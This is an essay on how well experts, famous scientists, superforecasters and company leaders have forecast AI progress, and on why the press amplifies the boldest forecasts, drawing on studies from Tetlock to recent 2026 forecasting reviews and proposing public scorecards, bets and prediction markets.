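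In *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat a forecaster who gives each of three possible outcomes the same chance. They did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but no better than well-informed professionals from other fields, and the better statistical models beat them easily. Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference to their accuracy.

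Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many smaller ideas and doubt themselves "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, partly because they learned more from their mistakes. When events proved them wrong, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a mistake should have cut someone's confidence from 80% to 40%, a fox would have cut it to about 56% and a hedgehog to about 72%.

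Thinking style also predicted accuracy, so Kristof can't be quite right that fame was "the only consistent predictor" of it. He also writes that famous experts did worse. LeCompte makes the narrower claim that experts who were more prominent in the media were more overconfident. The publisher's summary of Tetlock's book mentions only an inverse relationship between good judgement and the qualities the media prize in pundits.

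Overconfidence differs from ignorance, but it does worsen a forecaster's score. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalled that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of victory, while the most overconfident went as high as 95% or 98%. Both groups favoured the loser, but the first would have a Brier score of 0.49 and the second 0.90 to 0.96, where lower is better.

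None of these accounts gives the size of the link between fame and accuracy, so readers can't tell how far to discount a famous person's forecast. One estimate comes from CXO Advisory, an investment research site that graded 60 stock market forecasters and measured their fame by Google results in July 2011. The correlation between fame and accuracy was −0.05, practically zero, though with only 60 people the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2. This suggests that fame is useless as a guide to accuracy, but it doesn't show that famous forecasters are less accurate than others.

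Tetlock's results may not carry over to AI. Most things in politics change little from year to year, and his experts lost accuracy by expecting too much change, with hedgehogs expecting the most and doing worst. Since 2022, AI forecasters have usually lost accuracy by expecting too little change. A hedgehog whose one big idea was that more computation makes better models would have beaten most foxes in those years, but would have lost badly to them in the 1960s. Political commentators also usually can't make their own forecasts come true, whereas Musk could order his factory to build the Cybercab.

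### Citations and academic rank

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope tested more directly whether scientific achievement predicts accuracy. They had people do an effortful task under 15 different arrangements of pay or psychological encouragement, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast how much work people would do under each. The paper also compares the academics' forecasts with those of PhD students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample.

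Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments had no correlation with accuracy, so asking the most eminent professor would not have helped a reader get a better forecast. The academics did better than the non-experts at estimating the amounts, but not at putting the 15 arrangements in order. These results can differ because someone who guesses 200 points too high every time gets all the amounts wrong but the order right. An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pope (2016), identified "superforecasters" among the non-experts using measures such as effort and demonstrated ability. They beat the academics on forecasts that hadn't been used to select them.

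The study shows that differences in status among trained people do little to predict who will forecast well. It can't show that training is worthless, because all 208 experts were already successful academics. Forecasting how people behave in one experiment is also very different from predicting when a technology will arrive. But researchers in this field spend their careers studying such experiments, so if achievement improves forecasts, the effect should have been easy to find here.

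The average of the experts' forecasts beat 96% of the individual experts. For squared errors, the gain from averaging is exact:

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²,

where t is the true value, the xᵢ are the individual forecasts and m is their average. Suppose three scientists expect some machine in 2028, 2034 and 2046. Their average is 2036, and their forecasts have an average squared distance of 56 from it. If the machine arrives in 2035, the average squared error of the three is 57, but the error of their average is only 57 − 56 = 1. If it arrives in 2026, the individual figure is 156 and the average still has an error of 100. Averaging removes the errors that scatter in different directions but does nothing about an error that everyone shares. On AI, many forecasters have recently shared the same one.

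### Do AI specialists date AI better?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether people who work on AI are better than others at predicting when it will reach human level. They used the 95 dated predictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection, labelling 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. They reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

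Experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Twenty-one expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Experts also disagreed with each other, often by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that experts add any value on this question. They rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

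The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake, however. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Kurzweil, Brooks and I. J. Good were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others, depending on whether they had given reasons. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey for *Life*, was counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

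Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who work on AGI gave much earlier dates than outsiders, although the numbers are small. This could be because they know more, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

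Muehlhauser also objects that the predictions came mostly from a few circles. He sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel did in 2011 and 2012. These three groups supplied about 70% of the total. (Muehlhauser counts another 29 as "other", but that should be 19 if the total is 65.) The institute that paid for the search had also created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. If the searchers had known more people in machine learning, they might have found quite different dates. Many of the futurists had also read and talked to each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 18 independent forecasters would be.

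Even without these problems, the study could only compare predicted dates, not measure accuracy, because most of the dates were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala treated the cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years away as a bad sign. But a prediction like that made in 2010 put human-level AI between 2026 and 2035, which now looks quite reasonable.

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument holds up better. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and predicting when AI will arrive offers neither. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, while someone who predicts AI in 25 years may get one such lesson in a career. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a known amount of work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. To show why insight is harder to predict, Armstrong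 and Sotala asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when they wrote, would be proved.

### What published researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of these problems, because the organisers choose whom to ask and everyone answers the same questions. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. The writer Scott Alexander found in *Through a Glass Darkly* that, as of 2023, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six others too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right.

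Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with mostly different people. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the new group expected, and none on time or late. It had already reached some of them when the researchers answered. ChatGPT reached five more within three months, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents never had a real forecast. A researcher who wants to call a task hard but possible might answer "six years" in any year. That answer means 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey, so the earlier respondents look wiser than the later ones even though both reasoned the same way. The wording of the questions also strongly affected the answers. In 2016, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked instead when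 machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2138.

The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. AI had done it by 2026, which gives timing ratios of at most 0.2 and about 0.3. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd dates the AI solution of one, Navier–Stokes, to September 2026. The wait was less than two years instead of about 29, a ratio of 0.06. These researchers had published at the best conferences, and some were presumably building the systems themselves. They may have thought that proofs depended purely on insight, but automatic checking had turned part of the task into repetitive work.

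### Practised forecasters against specialists

One might expect superforecasters to avoid such errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

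| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

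An unbiased group would, on average, give about a 50% chance to a benchmark score at least as good as the actual one. Both groups gave much lower chances, and the superforecasters' were lower still. But progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one independent test than to four.

On climate technology, however, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their smaller errors on AI may owe as much to a general faith in technology as to knowledge of language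 models.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to either group did. The Institute found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the risk of human extinction, so a good record on short-term questions wouldn't show whether Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is too high or too low.

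Claims that superforecasters generally beat specialists also need some care. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, originally credited one result to "superforecasters" but later credited it to a forecasting project's best method of combining forecasts. A method that pools hundreds of people's forecasts benefits from averaging, whoever the people are.

Practice at forecasting may help people most when they have to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a spring 2026 survey that asked specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, repeating a question from the previous summer. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels, specialists by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters now also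 expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success sooner than the other groups did, by 2028, while the specialists' median was 2030 and the public's 2037.

They may still have underestimated progress, because before the survey closed a model could already manage three-hour tasks, about what all three groups expected for the end of the year. Group averages also hide wide disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard programming test were low, yet the top quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

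### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd reviewed forecasts from early 2025 to October 2026, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Researchers came closer but also expected progress to be slower than it was.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
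| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. If a score tends to double, someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% should expect it to go later from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

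Not all the forecasts were too low. Todd's own forecast that revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

For company leaders, whose forecasts ran slightly too fast, Todd suggests reading "six months" as six to 18 months, a timing ratio between 1 and 3. This range is a little generous, because Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code already has a ratio above 3.5 if it covered all professional programmers, and Musk's forecasts about cars did far worse. The period also favored the leaders, since someone who always expects rapid progress will look perceptive when progress is rapid, whether or not they have special knowledge. Eighteen months is too short to distinguish such knowledge from luck.

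A much less prestigious group forecast the first of those years remarkably well. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers on X and newsletter readers, to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. The table gives the group's median forecasts.

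| Question for the end of 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
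| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey respondents' FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect. It was also higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026, although he was more bullish than most of the Institute's panel. The respondents followed AI closely enough to answer such a survey for fun, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. A bias towards fast progress could explain part of their success, but they overestimated SWE-Bench scores, and those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it earlier.

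The forecasters predicted AI's test performance more accurately than its effects on the world. They had years of benchmark scores to extrapolate from but much less data on revenue and public opinion. Some also started from an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting it would have raised a typical high forecast only to about $19 billion.

### Which quality each study measured

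These results seem to conflict mainly because the studies tested different qualities.

| Study | What it measured | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | Fame and credentials, in politics | Neither makes a forecast more reliable, and fame may go with overconfidence |
| CXO Advisory | Fame, among stock-market forecasters | Fame says nothing about accuracy |
| DellaVigna and Pope | Achievement, among academics | Higher rank and more citations don't help |
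| Armstrong and Sotala | Whether a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement | Little about experts, nothing about accuracy |
| Surveys that Alexander compared | Achievement and closeness together | Publishing in the field doesn't make someone good at dating its progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | Closeness against practice | Equal overall, with specialists ahead on AI |
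| Epoch AI | Closeness with little seniority | Attentive juniors can forecast benchmarks well a year ahead |
| Todd | Closeness, practice and leadership of a company | Closeness helped in a period of fast progress |

None of these studies measured fame among people who forecast AI, so the case against trusting famous AI scientists more than obscure ones rests on evidence from politics and the stock market. The case is still fairly strong, because none of the studies found that fame or rank improved accuracy, and anyone who thinks AI is an exception should be able to explain why.

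Closeness to current research seems most likely to improve forecasts about AI, but probably only those about the next year or two. People who follow new models know the latest benchmark scores and which methods have just started to work. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a famous scientist who stopped doing research ten years ago may have less of it than a graduate student.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

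Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, was little known to the public when he posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay is a year-by-year story of the future that includes training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, wild excitement about AI in 2023, and programs that combine many language model calls to carry out a larger task. All of these came true more or less on his schedule.

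He also made mistakes. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a program, Cicero, that ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league. If that counts, the forecast was too cautious, with a ratio of about 0.3. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has happened much less than he predicted. As in the AI Digest survey, his forecasts were more accurate about AI's capabilities than about its effects on society.

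In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. He was better known by then because he had worked at OpenAI and left in protest. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, a timing ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4, and calls it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. The speed estimate comes from Kokotajlo's own organisation, and forecasters can be generous when they grade themselves, as Kurzweil was. But the scenario underestimated revenue, which is easier for outsiders to check. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Its boldest claims are about 2027 and can't be judged yet.

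The 2021 essay is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because people went back to it after its predictions had turned out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it had a large audience from the start. People would have remembered it even if its predictions had failed.

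## Why the public hears the boldest forecasts

Few people had heard of Kokotajlo in 2021, and most people hear about the future of AI from scientists and executives who are already famous. Before a forecast reaches the public, a journalist chooses the speaker, the speaker decides what to say, and an editor fits it into a headline. A bold forecast has an advantage at each step, even if everyone involved is honest.

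### Who gets quoted

Journalists return to the same few people. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted news mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the same number in the United States. The ten most mentioned received 77% of all mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the specialists in each country had none. There was no significant link between how often other researchers cited specialists and how often the press mentioned them.

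Ties to industry mattered far more. The 16% of specialists who had them received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. Technology companies have large press offices, and one British reporter estimated getting at least one email about AI every day. But prominence could also lead to industry ties, because companies like to hire academics who are already well known.

The reporters whom the Reuters Institute interviewed had practical reasons to keep using familiar sources, since a new source takes time to find and may not say anything usable. One journalist admitted to sticking for too long with "somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well". Some also reused quotations from other outlets, so a scientist who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more.

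More recent counts also find that industry dominates. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined only New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. She found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to present people from outside the industry as sceptics, and it called one Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that about a third of sources in British coverage in 2018 came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The two studies counted different things, so they don't show that industry's share has doubled.

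The word "AI" may have changed whom reporters quote about automation. According to a summary of *AI hype in journalism*, they used to quote mainly government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once they called the subject AI.

Even a reporter who picks researchers at random is likely to hear a bold forecast after asking enough of them. Suppose 5% of researchers sincerely expect human-level AI within two years. A reporter who asks one researcher has a 5% chance of hearing that forecast, but a reporter who asks 40 has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of hearing it at least once, and it will probably be the most quotable of the 40 answers.

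### A prize for standing out

Speakers also have reasons to say something different from everyone else. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) explains why, using a model in which all forecasters have the same information and know the true probabilities. In the model, occasional users of forecasts go to whoever was most accurate last time, so a forecaster gains much more from being right when few others were.

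Suppose 100 forecasters agree that outcome A has an 80% chance and outcome B 20%. Everyone who predicts the right outcome gets an equal share of a prize of 1, which stands for publicity. If 99 of them predict A, the last one can expect 0.8/100 = 0.008 from predicting A too. If she predicts B, she can expect 0.2, because she has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize. Her expected share is therefore 25 times larger if she predicts the outcome she thinks is less likely.

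Other forecasters can make the same calculation, and each one who switches to B reduces the reward for the next.

| Forecasters who say B | Expected prize for saying A | Expected prize for saying B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

Switching stops at 20, when both forecasts pay the same. A fifth of the forecasters now predict B, although all 100 think A is four times as likely. In general, if outcome x has probability f(x) and n(x) people predict it, each of them can expect f(x)/n(x) of the prize. People keep moving until this ratio is the same for every outcome, so with N forecasters

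n(x) = N × f(x).

The share of forecasts for each outcome therefore matches its probability. Someone who heard all 100 could work out the right odds by counting. But if a television producer invites one guest from each side, B looks like an even bet, and if the producer invites only the guest with the more surprising forecast, B looks likely.

Most employers also want their forecasters to be accurate, so the full model subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. In the two-outcome example, if the penalty for a wrong forecast is 0.01, the number of people who say B falls from 20 to about 13. The penalty has to reach 0.32, almost a third of the prize, before everyone stops saying B.

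Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. They expected independent consultants, who depend on publicity, to differ most from the average forecast, and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to differ least. The consultants' forecasts differed from the average forecast by a mean of 0.82 percentage points, and the industrial companies' by 0.37. Standing out didn't make forecasters more accurate. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average forecast over the whole period.

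This evidence is indirect. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed, and independent consultants may have had worse information or too much confidence in their own methods. The model also assumes that people say things they don't believe, and nobody can observe whether they do.

The simpler "Rolodex hypothesis", which the paper also discusses, may fit AI better. Under this hypothesis, forecasters get publicity for extreme views whether or not they turn out to be right, because journalists know whom to call when they need an optimist or a pessimist. A forecaster who wants those calls should always err in the same direction. Musk has nearly always predicted self-driving cars too early, and reporters can rely on Marcus for a sceptical view of language models. But both men would behave the same way if they sincerely held those opinions.

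Company leaders can also gain from a forecast long before anyone knows whether it is right. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, describe a sociological view that hype changes the present, for instance when investors fund a technology because of the returns they expect. An AI company that raises billions on a bold forecast can buy more chips, which makes the forecast a little more likely to come true. Laster and colleagues looked for forecasts biased towards outcomes that would help the forecaster's industry and found almost none. However, faster economic growth helps most industries, so their data could hardly have revealed such a bias.

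### What the headline keeps

Headlines have room for the event and perhaps the date, so they tend to omit the conditions and probabilities. Hawking's warning was about "full" AI, and Hinton gave radiologists five years but said it might be ten. The phrase "white-collar bloodbath" came from Axios, not Amodei. At worst, the journalist supplies the forecast too, as probably happened with Minsky in *Life*.

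The technology writer Bode (2026) complains in *“CEO Said A Thing!” Journalism* that American reporters repeat executives' claims without context, correction or challenge. He blames the business interests of the companies that own the press. His article is a polemic and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Studies show that actual coverage is more mixed. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles in three leading American daily newspapers were generally cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. This suggests that much of the hype comes from stories with only one kind of source, and that reporters can reduce it a lot by interviewing one more person.

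Gloomy stories are common too. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI puts unusual emphasis on caution. Much of the difference from other regions disappears once the researchers account for the negative tone of North American news in general. A forecast of mass unemployment suits that style of reporting, just as a forecast of miracle cures suits a company's press release. Both are bolder than a forecast that software will probably improve somewhat next year.

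A cautious tone also doesn't guarantee that reporters question the forecast itself. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study that found American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers presented AI as inevitable. The researchers think this served the big technology companies. Calling AI inevitable is itself a forecast, but nobody can score it because it has no date.

Nobody seems to have counted how often news stories give a probability with a forecast about AI, or mention what the speaker stands to gain from it. Researchers could do this fairly easily by taking every article that quotes a dated forecast and recording whether it includes a probability, the speaker's financial interest and any earlier forecast on the same subject. Until then, the claim that the press usually omits these details rests on examples, and critics may have picked the worst ones.

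### Who checks afterwards

Most of the audience for a five-year forecast has forgotten it by the time it can be checked. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* (2026) that "what is missing is follow-up reporting". Reporters have moved on to the next product before anyone could know whether the last one worked. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute adds that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic partly defends them, saying that when the head of a company says its product will put most people out of work, reporters have to ask about it.

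Journalists sometimes revisit old forecasts, but mostly ones that are already famous. They have written about Hinton's radiology forecast for years. MIT Technology Review also published a package of articles called *Hype Correction*, one of which examined the claim that AI would eliminate the need for certain professions, using lawyers as a test case.

Business Week printed a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest. Laster and colleagues point out that newspapers and newsletters had good reason not to name the worst forecasters, who might otherwise have stopped taking part in the surveys. An economist who made a bold forecast could therefore expect praise if it proved right and no coverage if it proved wrong.

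### People who called the extreme event

If audiences mainly remember successes, they may trust the wrong people. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, even though it looks impressive. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal.

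In the newspaper data, the analyst who correctly predicted six extreme events, more than any other analyst, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to predict a bout of high inflation. He credited his prediction to a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

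The public hears the boldest forecasts mostly because forecasters who often predict extremes have more famous successes, even if they are wrong more often overall. Suppose inflation is extreme in 5 of 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts an extreme only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens twice, and is right both times. A wild forecaster predicts an extreme 30 times and is right four times. The wild forecaster has twice as many famous successes but is wrong in 27 quarters (26 false alarms and one missed extreme), while the careful one is wrong in three. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, so they are also more likely to make the correct ones.

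Denrell chose these forecasters partly because they had no incentive to be optimistic, unlike television pundits, who need viewers. But the Wall Street Journal featured the most accurate participant in its survey in a separate article, which gave forecasters a reason to make extreme predictions, whether high or low. Some who did so may have had good judgement and been trying to win. The study also covers only three years of forecasts, so the worst record may be partly due to bad luck.

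Readers are also easily swayed by a biased selection of examples, even when they can see the bias. In the experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, some participants read about successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, and others read about successful companies whose founders had all graduated. They then bet on a new company, with rewards that depended on the result. Those who had read about dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who had read about graduates, although they acknowledged that the examples were biased.

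An article that lists only a futurist's correct predictions will probably have a similar effect, and warning readers that the list is selective may not help much. But the experiment didn't vary how confident anyone sounded or tell participants about anyone's earlier mistakes, so it can't show whether audiences reward confidence for its own sake or punish people who turn out to be wrong. Tetlock found that prominent experts tend to be overconfident. This may be because confident experts get more invitations, but fame could also make people more confident.

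Musk's career suggests that forecasters suffer little for being wrong. He has missed his deadlines for self-driving cars for more than ten years, yet his new forecasts still get wide coverage. But people may keep listening because he has also built successful car and rocket companies.

### When the bold forecasts were right

People who discounted every bold forecast they read in the last two years would have misjudged AI's progress. Most forecasters, including superforecasters, underestimated AI, while Schmidt's forecast about mathematicians sounded like hype and came true on time. Someone who listened only to company leaders would have had a better idea of what was coming than someone who listened to the typical researcher.

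The contest model is consistent with this. The forecaster who says B for publicity has the same information as everyone else and would say B whether or not it was going to happen, so her forecast isn't evidence for or against B. A reader who thought B had a 20% chance before hearing her should still think so, and shouldn't lower the estimate to 10% because she was seeking attention.

The model also assumes that forecasters know the true probabilities. If all 100 believe that B has a 20% chance when it has a 60% chance, 20 of them will still predict B. They will be right more often than the other 80, even though they chose B only to get attention. Something similar may have happened with AI, where the typical forecast was too low and anyone who went well above it for any reason tended to look wise.

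Denrell and Fang's result has a similar limit. Bold forecasters do badly in their model because extreme outcomes are very rare. For AI since 2022, results that most forecasters considered extreme have been fairly common, so people who regularly predicted them have had good records. Extreme results seldom stay this common for long in inflation and interest rates, and they may not in AI either.

The incentive also rewards bold skepticism. When Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", his dismissal was as bold as the forecast and just as quotable. LeCun's claim that language models are "doomed" spread for the same reason. The press tends to filter out more moderate views, such as that of a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance of something within five years and isn't sure how to define it. That researcher may be wrong too, but the public rarely gets to compare such forecasts with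 the bolder ones.

### Scorecards, bets and AI forecasters

The most obvious remedy is to score forecasts publicly. Brooks and Marcus already score their own, but people judge their own forecasts generously, so someone else should do it, and should fix the wording and the list of forecasts in advance. A complete record helps more than a warning that the examples are selective, since participants in the experiment with company founders could already see that they were.

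A badly designed scorecard could make things worse. The surveys that Laster and colleagues studied were public scorecards, and the publicity for each year's winner rewarded forecasters for standing out. The Brier score rewards honesty only when forecasters want a good average score. Someone who mainly wants to finish first in a large field has to be right when others are wrong, so exaggerating improves their chances. A scorecard should therefore report everyone's results over many years, including the worst, and shouldn't name an annual winner.

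When newspapers quote a forecast that gives a date, they could add the speaker's previous forecast on the same subject and what the speaker stands to gain. For Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars, this would take one sentence. One British outlet already tracks the gender of the people it quotes so that its reporters notice when they keep going back to the same sources. An editor could track forecasts in the same way.

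Bets make errors expensive, and in the contest model more expensive errors lead to fewer insincere forecasts. Both sides also have to agree on a definition, as Kurzweil and Kapor did. But a bet discourages insincere forecasts only if the stake is large compared with the value of the publicity. Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million, which is less than 0.01% of the $18 billion valuation Musk was seeking for xAI in 2024, so losing would hardly have hurt Musk. People can also refuse to bet, and those least confident in their forecasts have the most reason to refuse.

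Prediction markets avoid the problem of refusal because anyone can take the other side of a bet. Two large markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, have been making deals with news publishers. Printing a market price beside a chief executive's forecast would give readers a second opinion from people who lose money when they are wrong. In *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets*, Jaźwińska (2026) doubts that journalism gains from these deals. *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (Robinson, 2026), also in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes "news" accounts that have ties to betting markets and spread false stories. Markets work best for questions that close soon, since few people want to lock up their money until 2040 to correct a price.

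AI forecasters now match top human forecasters, and they could cheaply supply the moderate forecasts that the public rarely hears. A newspaper could use several models to estimate the probability of every forecast it prints, update the estimates monthly, and publish the scores. Models have no speaking fees at stake, and they can keep checking old predictions, which people may find tedious. They could also find and score forecasts, as two models did for Marcus's claims.

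AI models would be least trustworthy as forecasters when the subject is AI. The companies that build them profit from optimism about AI, so a newspaper could hardly rely on OpenAI's model alone to judge Altman's forecasts. The models are also trained on much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap, and averaging ten of them would help much less than averaging ten independent people. If most writers on AI before 2026 expected slow progress, a model trained on their work could easily make the same mistake. A reporter who asks ten models when AGI will arrive can also still put the earliest date in the headline.
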